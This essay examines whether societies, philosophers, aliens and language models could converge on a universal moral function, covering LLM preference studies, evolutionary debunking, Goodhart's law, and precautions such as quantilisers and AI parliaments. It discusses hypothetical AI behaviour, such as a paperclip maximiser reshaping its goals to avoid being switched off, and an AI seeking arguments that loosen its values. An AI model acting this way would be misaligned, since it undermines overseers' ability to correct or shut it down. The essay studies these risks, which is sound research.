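The trolley answers are also hard to match with a simple moral function. A function that only counted deaths would recommend both diverting the trolley and pushing the man, because each leads to one death instead of five. But the most popular answers were to divert the trolley and not to push the man.

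People come closest to agreeing about ends when asked about the experience machine, a device that would give them whatever experiences they wanted while they lay unaware of the real world. Most respondents wouldn't enter, which suggests that they want something besides pleasant experiences. But some might refuse only because other people need them, and those who do want something else may not all want the same thing.

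Bourget and Chalmers say it isn't clear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. On one question in their survey, about 49% of respondents who specialise in normative ethics favour vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 45% of all respondents, so the specialists are closer to an even split. They may differ from other philosophers in ways unrelated to reflection, but the figures don't suggest that expertise produces consensus on this question.

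Philosophers are also divided about the decision theory behind evidential cooperation. On Newcomb's problem, 39% of respondents favored taking both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, and 31% favored taking only one.

### Agreement produced by selection

Human societies could agree on rules even if nobody had discovered a moral truth. Suppose that half of 1,000 societies have a norm against theft among their members. In each generation, a society with the norm has a 90% chance of surviving, and a society without it has an 80% chance. After 20 generations, we should expect about 61 societies with the norm and 6 without it. The share of societies with the norm would have risen from 50% to about 91%, although no society had adopted or abandoned it.

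Curry and colleagues give a similar explanation of their results. Natural selection favoured genes for cooperation in many species, and humans then invented further rules and institutions that helped them cooperate. The theory also predicts that a society whose members mostly deal with relatives should put more weight on family, while one that depends on trade with strangers should put more weight on fairness. If that is right, the process that gave societies the same list of values also led them to weight those values differently.

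This doesn't show that the shared rules are mistaken. Perhaps cooperation helps societies survive because it makes people's lives go better, and is good for the same reason. But selection would have spread the rules whether or not they were good, and it could also spread a cruel rule. If societies that attacked their neighbours survived more often, hostility to outsiders would become common.

Agents could also agree without any history of selection, because some things are useful for almost any goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) compares this to how we can be fairly confident that a stranger values health and wealth, even if we have no idea what else they care about. Similarly, an intelligent agent with almost any final goal has reason to stay safe, gather resources and improve its abilities. Some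 writers call these "universal instrumental values".

These instrumental values come closer to being universal than anything in the ethnographies, but they make a poor moral function. If only resources were good in themselves, the best possible universe would be an enormous stockpile that nobody ever used. Neither the paperclip society nor the staple society would want that. Sharing these values can even make conflict worse, since both societies find wire useful and so compete for it.

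### Agents that rewrite their own goals

An agent might adopt something as a final goal because it is useful, as in Bostrom's example of keeping promises. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that is still weak enough for its programmers to switch off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once they could no longer switch it off. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and makes its code easier to inspect. It expects to end up with more paperclips this way than if it were switched off.

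Such a change makes sense only if the agent expects to do better by its current standards, cares how others treat it, and can show others at least part of its utility function. An agent far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change.

Miller and colleagues think many agents might end up with almost the same utility function under extreme competition. Suppose AI systems with equal technology compete for scarce resources, and falling slightly behind is fatal. If others prefer to deal with whoever cares most about being a good partner, each system has to care about this a little more than its rivals. Unless they agree to limit the competition, the survivors will have given up nearly everything else they wanted.

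Agents might still not converge on one function. Suppose that when an aggressive agent meets a passive one, the aggressive agent gets 4 and the passive one gets 1. Two passive agents get 2 each, and two aggressive agents fight and get nothing. If two-thirds of agents are aggressive, both types do equally well, so neither replaces the other.

A function that survived this competition also wouldn't have to be kind. When two agents are dividing $100, one that would hate to accept less than $80 can expect to get $80 from an ordinary bargainer, but two such agents would get nothing. Miller and colleagues also describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that agree to value both products equally. A powerful third agent, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its values. Under their compromise utility function, the extra thumbtacks justify the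 change, so both agree. All three agents then have the same values, and the former paperclip maximiser wants to get rid of paperclips.

### Language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, using pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions. They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. More capable models tended to have more similar utility functions.

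Later studies support part of this. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave five American and five Chinese models questions based on 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit. Each answer expressed one of ten values, such as security or benevolence. The researchers counted how often each model chose each value, and the correlation between any two models' counts was at least 0.99. Among 47 people in the United States, the correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

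That contrast probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Two models could choose each value equally often but in different dilemmas. Each person also answered only about 110 questions, while the models answered thousands, so chance had more effect on the human profiles. The average of the human answers had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' average.

Models agree less when they have to do what they choose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between tasks and then start work on them. The median correlation between two models' preferences was about 0.79 for types of question but only around 0.5 to 0.6 for work from different industries, and some pairs had correlations close to zero. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated economic preferences that differed almost fourfold between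 model families. According to Wang and colleagues, all the models in that study disliked financial risk, but to very different degrees.

The strongest challenge is that a model may not have one fixed utility function. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make similar choices with no setting, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across settings was about 2.5 times the lowest. The value of a human life in money typically varied almost twofold. So the same model can rank two outcomes the same way in different settings but differ on how much better one is than the other.

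It is also unclear whether these preferences work like human wants. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.32 between the values models claimed on a questionnaire and those they chose in the dilemmas, though the correlation for people was little higher, at 0.41. According to Wang and colleagues, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found that using models' preferences as incentives did not reliably improve their work.

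Shared training could explain much of the agreement. Language models first learn to predict huge amounts of mostly human text, and developers then train them further to be helpful and avoid harm. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlap in the text makes the models' values similar, while Huang and colleagues credit the later training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) supports a role for the text. It found that models already distinguished between several kinds of moral concern before the later training, which then changed these distinctions.

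*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced phrases in one model's English answers to moral questions back to its training data. About 96% of the matching documents came from the first stage of training and 3% from the last. But the first stage contains far more text, so we would expect most matches to come from there even if the last stage strongly affected the model's values.

The later training may also push models apart. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked models to rate 116 moral violations and found that models from the same developer tended to give similar ratings. More capable models' ratings were usually further from the average American's, mainly because these models gave less weight to loyalty and authority. Kirgis couldn't tell which stage of training caused the differences.

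To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare models that learned from different bodies of text, with and without the same later training. None of these studies did so. Even if such models agreed, they would all have learned from human writing, so their agreement would be only weak evidence about minds that had not.

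## How an approximation of the moral function could be wrong

Suppose a universal moral function exists, and someone makes a best guess at it from what humans, philosophers and language models agree on. The guess could be wrong because everyone who agrees has made the same mistake, or because the true answer is much harder to find than the obvious one. Even a nearly correct guess could lead to terrible results if a powerful agent maximised it.

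### Values that evolution would have given us anyway

Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts this example from the philosopher Richard Joyce to explain arguments that treat natural selection as such a pill.

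Street uses an argument of this kind against moral realism. She argues that it would be an unlikely coincidence if natural selection had led us to independent moral facts. A realist might reply that it was no coincidence, because selection favoured ancestors who could recognise those facts. But a simpler biological hypothesis often explains the same evidence. For example, nearly everyone thinks that parents have reason to look after their children, and ancestors who did so left more descendants whether or not it was right.

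Selection presumably favours care for offspring on many other planets too. A million alien civilisations might therefore agree with us about it because selection gave them all the same belief, whether or not it is true. Asking a million more would not correct that shared bias.

The main realist reply, defended by Enoch and others, is that some third factor could explain why our values match the moral facts. If survival is generally good, then selection led us to value things that really are good when it led us to value what helped our ancestors survive. Critics object that this explanation assumes a moral claim, when moral claims are what is in dispute. Realists answer that every defence of a way of forming beliefs has to assume something. For example, we can't check whether our eyesight is reliable without using it.

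This seems a reasonable defence of having moral beliefs at all, but it gives less support to any particular moral function. Charles Darwin imagined that if people had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. If killing brothers had helped the hive survive, a philosopher among them could use the realist's reply to defend the duty. Even if survival is good, the reply doesn't show that selection led us to weigh survival against freedom correctly.

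Debunking arguments can also undermine moral beliefs if anti-realism is true. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong but would give up this belief after learning how it evolved. If moral truth for them is whatever they would still believe after reflection, the evolutionary facts count against the belief, even though there was no independent moral truth that evolution could have failed to track.

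Dale and Saad ask what debunking arguments mean for choosing the values of AI systems. An argument that debunked every value would leave nothing to choose. Even the instruction "do whatever the true moral theory says" relies on a judgement about what is worth doing. Arguments that debunk only some values are more useful. Some philosophers think that evolutionary explanations undermine our preference for our own species or our desire for retribution, but not our concern for everyone's welfare, which evolution was less likely to produce.

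A debunking argument might remove a value from consideration or only change its weight. Suppose Priya has a credence of 50% in a view that favours her own species, 40% in one that counts all sentient beings equally, and 10% in a third view that she has never taken very seriously. If a debunking argument reduces her credence in the first view to 20% and the other two stay in the same ratio, they rise to 64% and 16%. The third view then has nearly as much weight as the first.

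An AI system that stopped favouring one species because the preference was tribal might wrongly conclude, on the same grounds, that friends and family don't matter. Dale and Saad therefore think AI systems should err on the side of changing their values too little. A mistaken change could be catastrophic, whereas people can often make a missed improvement later.

### When the obvious answer is the wrong guess

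A focal point can also mislead someone who reasons carefully about what others would say. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch imagines a moral question to which 10% of civilisations would answer "good" for a simple reason, 20% would answer "bad" for a simple reason, and 70% would answer "good" for a reason that is very hard to understand.

Suppose 70% of civilisations say "good" for a difficult reason, and two-thirds of the other 30% say "bad". Altogether, 80% say "good". But if we can't follow the difficult reason, we can predict only the answers of the 30%, so we would probably guess that "bad" is the focal answer. Assuming that the remaining 70% are evenly divided wouldn't correct the mistake, because "bad" would still lead by 55% to 45%. To correct it, we would have to suspect that more than 57% of the civilisations we don't understand say "good", without knowing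 why they would.

"Good" might not be the focal answer either. These percentages describe what civilisations think about the question before they try to match each other's answers. If those who understand the difficult reason know how many others understand it, they can safely say "good". But if each of them fears it is one of the few to understand, it may say "bad" because it expects the others to rely on simple reasons. "Bad" would then be the true focal answer, even though most civilisations had a reason to reject it. Critch thinks more successful civilisations may be better at understanding difficult arguments, which would favour "good".

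We might also just project our own intuitions onto imaginary aliens. To guard against this, Critch recommends deliberately looking for cases where the cosmic answer conflicts with ours. Critch's tentative example is that it is Schelling-good to acknowledge that AI systems might have experiences that matter morally, although many people today would disagree. The advice is sensible, but it helps only with arguments we can find. Critch speculates that a mathematical proof might someday show that a simple argument could not be overturned by any longer one, but doesn't offer such a proof.

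### How much value a small error could cost

An approximation of the moral function that is nearly right might still miss most of what matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue this in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). They give extinction a value of 0 and the best future we could realistically achieve a value of 1. A future worth 0.5 is as good as a 50-50 chance of extinction or that best future, and they call any future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great".

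They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live in peace, do almost anything they want, and have restored Earth's environment. This society could still have a serious flaw that its inhabitants don't notice. They might own digital minds that deserve rights, have far fewer people than would be ideal, or have banned a very valuable experience because it seemed unnatural. A mistake about a single free parameter, such as how to compare kinds of pleasure, could be enough to cause such a flaw.

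Such flaws greatly reduce the value of a future if that value is the product of several factors. Suppose there are ten factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and a future scores 90% on each. Its value is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% of the maximum. If nine factors are perfect and one is at 10%, the value is only 10%. If value were the average of the factors, these two futures would be worth 90% and 91%.

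Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider futures whose value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Three-quarters of these futures are worth less than 0.034, while about one in a thousand is worth more than 0.48. A future at the 75th percentile is therefore worth only about 7% as much as one at the 99.9th percentile.

This model shows how a narrow target could arise, but whether the factors multiply is itself a moral question. Many people would think a world of happy, free clones is worth a great deal despite its lack of diversity. The factors may also be correlated, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well might be good at avoiding other mistakes.

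Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore examine which kinds of moral view make the target narrow.

| How the view measures value | What a mostly great future requires | Target |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to resources, without limit | Most reachable resources, put to nearly the best use | Narrow |
| With a limit on the value of the whole universe | Much the same | Narrow |
| With a low limit on what humanity adds, counting good and bad separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere | Narrow |
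| With a low limit on what humanity adds, applied to good minus bad | Enough good left over after subtracting the bad | Wide |

Total utilitarianism is an example of the first kind. We could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. A limit on the value of the whole universe makes little difference, because the universe is so large that humanity could barely change its total value. Over such a small range, value still grows almost in proportion to resources.

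A lower cap on the value humanity can add seems easier to approach, since one excellent solar system might provide most of that value. But if a moral view with this cap counts bad things separately, one terrible solar system can cancel most of the value. The reachable universe has about 10²² stars, so a civilisation that filled it would have to keep bad uses below one part in 10²² of its resources.

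Only the last kind of view implies that a wide range of futures would be mostly great, and it also has strange consequences. Suppose the good and bad things in several million galaxies exactly balance, so that the future is no better than extinction. Adding one pleasant solar system would then make the future mostly great. Views like this may also imply that extinction is preferable if they put no limit on how bad things can get, because a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of an excellent one.

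The views with narrow targets are hard to accept too. If such a view is right, a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction could be better than a guaranteed future that seems wonderful. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this is unintuitive, and add that the gamble could be better in this sense and still be wrong to take. Someone who finds even the comparison absurd has a reason to doubt these views, but would have to accept one of the other strange consequences instead.

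### What maximising does to an error

A guess at the moral function is a proxy, something an agent pursues in place of what matters. Suppose a society has 10 units of resources and spends x on happiness and y on freedom. The true value is x × y, because neither is worth anything without the other. Someone guesses that the value is 0.9x + 0.1y. A person who was 90% confident that only happiness matters and 10% confident that only freedom does would arrive at this proxy by using expected choiceworthiness.

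| x | y | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.6 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 0 |

A society that started with x = 2 and followed the proxy for a while would find that it worked well, since the true value would rise from 16 to 25. If the society continued until the proxy reached its maximum, it would lose all of that value.

The main problem is that the proxy adds happiness and freedom instead of multiplying them. Even 0.51x + 0.49y would lead the society to spend everything on happiness. If the proxy were x⁰·⁹ × y⁰·¹ instead, the society would choose x = 9 and y = 1, for a true value of 9. With exponents of 0.6 and 0.4, it would choose x = 6 and y = 4, for a true value of 24 out of a possible 25. So a moderate error in the weights may reduce the true value only slightly if the function has the right form.

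This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a version in which strong optimisation takes an agent beyond the range where the proxy and the goal are correlated, often with little warning. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that, across a wide range of simulated environments, optimising for an imperfect proxy often improved results on the true goal up to a critical point and then made them worse.

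A proxy can go wrong by leaving something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but reward it only for the first two. In the paper's simulation, total value rises at first and then falls, as the system sacrifices diversity and well-being for small gains in revenue and engagement. The paper proves that if such trade-offs keep getting worse and the neglected goods can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually push total value below any given level.

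An approximation could also be wrong if it rewards everything people value but trades those things off at different rates than people would. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that, among all the outcomes in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse, some such proxy will select the one people like least. For example, a system that runs a restaurant might value both the number of meals and the satisfaction of customers, yet sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

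These results show that disastrous proxies exist, but they don't show that people are likely to choose one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of a system that slightly overvalues situations in which humans drink green tea. The system has the wrong goal, but it needn't sacrifice anything important to get people to drink more tea.

How much harm a proxy does also depends on how large its errors can be. Suppose an agent scores each option by its true value plus a random error. If true values and errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, then on average half of a high score is real, and options with higher scores still tend to be better. But suppose one option in a thousand has an error of 100, far more than any option is worth, and the other scores are accurate. An agent that searches ten options will usually find the best of them. An agent that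 searches 10,000 will find about ten options with huge errors and pick the best of those, so it does no better than if it had searched ten accurately scored options.

In this example the extra searching is useless but harmless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, further optimisation damages the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on how common extreme errors are. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation remains useful when extreme true values are more common than extreme errors. We don't know which case applies to ethics. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a few uses of resources are far better than the rest, which would make it more likely that optimisation remains useful. But an approximation of the moral function could be most mistaken about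 unfamiliar futures, and those are the ones a powerful maximiser would explore.

### Leaving a mistaken focal point

Agents might discover that their shared function is wrong and still be unable to give it up. Suppose 1,000 civilisations all use function A in their dealings with each other, and then all learn that function B is better. The benefit of using a function is the share of civilisations that use it, multiplied by 2 for A and by 3 for B. While everyone uses A, each civilisation gets 2. A civilisation that switched to B on its own would get 0.003. Switching is better for a civilisation only once more than 40% use B, although all would be better off if they switched together.

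People solve such problems by announcing a change publicly. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right early one morning in September 1967, after years of preparation. Distant civilisations can't announce a date, so each would have to work out that the others had found the error, expected everyone else to have found it, and would switch at the same time. That is especially unlikely if the reason for preferring B is as hard to understand as the one in Critch's case.

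Evidential cooperation might help, but in this example a civilisation would need to think that more than two-thirds of the others would switch if it did. Otherwise, it would expect to do better if everyone stayed with A.

Some commitments are harder to undo than a convention. Agents may have built the function into machines that protect their goals from change, or used it to divide up the galaxies. One possible catastrophe that Moorhouse and MacAskill list is a first generation that can permanently fix its values before it has reflected on them.

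### Precautions and what they cost

The simplest precaution is to maximise less. Cross and colleagues suggest a quantiliser, which chooses at random from the options that score best on its proxy. Suppose the society with 10 units chooses at random from the top 20% of all possible divisions. It will spend between 8 and 10 units on happiness, and the true value will average about 8.7 instead of 0. If only happiness had mattered, the true value would have averaged 9 instead of 10. That loss is small, but it would be larger if the best options were both very rare and far better than the rest. A quantiliser also isn't guaranteed to beat a random choice from all the divisions, which would have averaged 16.7 in the first case.

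Another precaution is to limit how much any one good can count. If the proxy ignores anything above 6 units of either good, the society will spend 6 on happiness and 4 on freedom, for a true value of 24. But the limits have to suit the circumstances. With a budget of 100, a society that kept the same limits would have no reason to spend more than 6 on either good, and might end up with a value of 36 when it could have had 2,500. There is a similar problem with choosing a moral view with bounded value because it makes mistakes less serious. If value really has no such limit, the mistakes are just as serious as before.

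Agents could also divide their resources among several theories. Splitting the 10 units equally between happiness and freedom gives the best result if the two multiply, but only half the possible value if only one matters. If the best future requires putting nearly everything to one use, spreading resources evenly across ten theories sends at least nine-tenths elsewhere, unless several theories recommend the same thing. And if value is a product of many factors, each share could still be used in a way that gets a different factor wrong.

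Some choices can't be split. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two plans. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The bolder plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. They evaluate both plans using three versions of utilitarianism that disagree about whether value has limits, and the result depends on the exchange rate used to compare value across the theories. If the rate is set so that all three agree about how much better the best future is than extinction, the cautious plan is far better and the bolder one is worse than extinction. Another plausible rate makes the bolder plan much better, while giving the theories equal variance slightly favours the cautious one. Considering several theories therefore doesn't remove the risk of a bad guess,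 because the exchange rate is also a guess.

Delay gives people time to improve their approximation of the function before they do something irreversible. MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can reach a near-best future without knowing in advance what that would be. In viatopia, extinction risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully.

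Suppose acting on the right function is worth 100 and acting on the wrong one is worth 10. If our current chance of being right is 40%, acting immediately has an expected value of 46. If a century of research would raise this chance to 70%, waiting has an expected value of 73, less whatever we risk losing in the meantime. Waiting is then better unless the chance of losing everything in the meantime is more than 37%.

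This calculation leaves out those who would be harmed during the delay, such as the billions of animals that farmers would slaughter every year while people reflected. Delay also works only if everyone waits. Someone would have to restrain those who refused, and whoever had the power to do so might use it to impose their own values. Waiting would also favor some moral views over others, such as the view that most of space should stay empty, because space would stay empty for as long as the delay lasted.

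Keeping the function open to revision avoids some of these problems, because people can act while they learn. When the society spends 2 units on happiness and 8 on freedom, a little more happiness is worth about four times as much as a little more freedom. The proxy 0.8x + 0.2y is therefore accurate for small changes from that point. If the society recalculated the weights after every small step, the weights would become equal at x = 5 and y = 5, and the society would stop there, at the best division.

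Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular revision can work similarly, even if each proxy leaves some values out. People have to know which values matter most at the moment, and the agent must change the world slowly enough for them to respond, use resources efficiently, and not obstruct the revisions. If the agent might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. Alternatively, the agent could leave everything outside its proxy exactly as it was, but it would need a way to protect many things that nobody has written down.

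A revisable function is also less useful for cooperation, because partners can't be sure what it will recommend next year. Bad arguments can mislead an agent that changes its values in response to arguments. Dale and Saad warn that an AI system might seek out debunking arguments that would leave it with values easier to satisfy.

One proposal is to give power to a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. An argument that misled one member would then be less likely to mislead enough of them for the parliament to act on it. To test the parliament, researchers could give its members fabricated evidence that evolution explains away our belief that early death is bad, then see whether they voted to kill a fictional person in return for a slightly larger budget.

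Such a parliament would often do nothing, which is usually safer than acting but can be disastrous for a system driving on a motorway. Its members might collude or talk each other into the same mistake. The parliament could also be slow to accept a true correction that only some members could understand.
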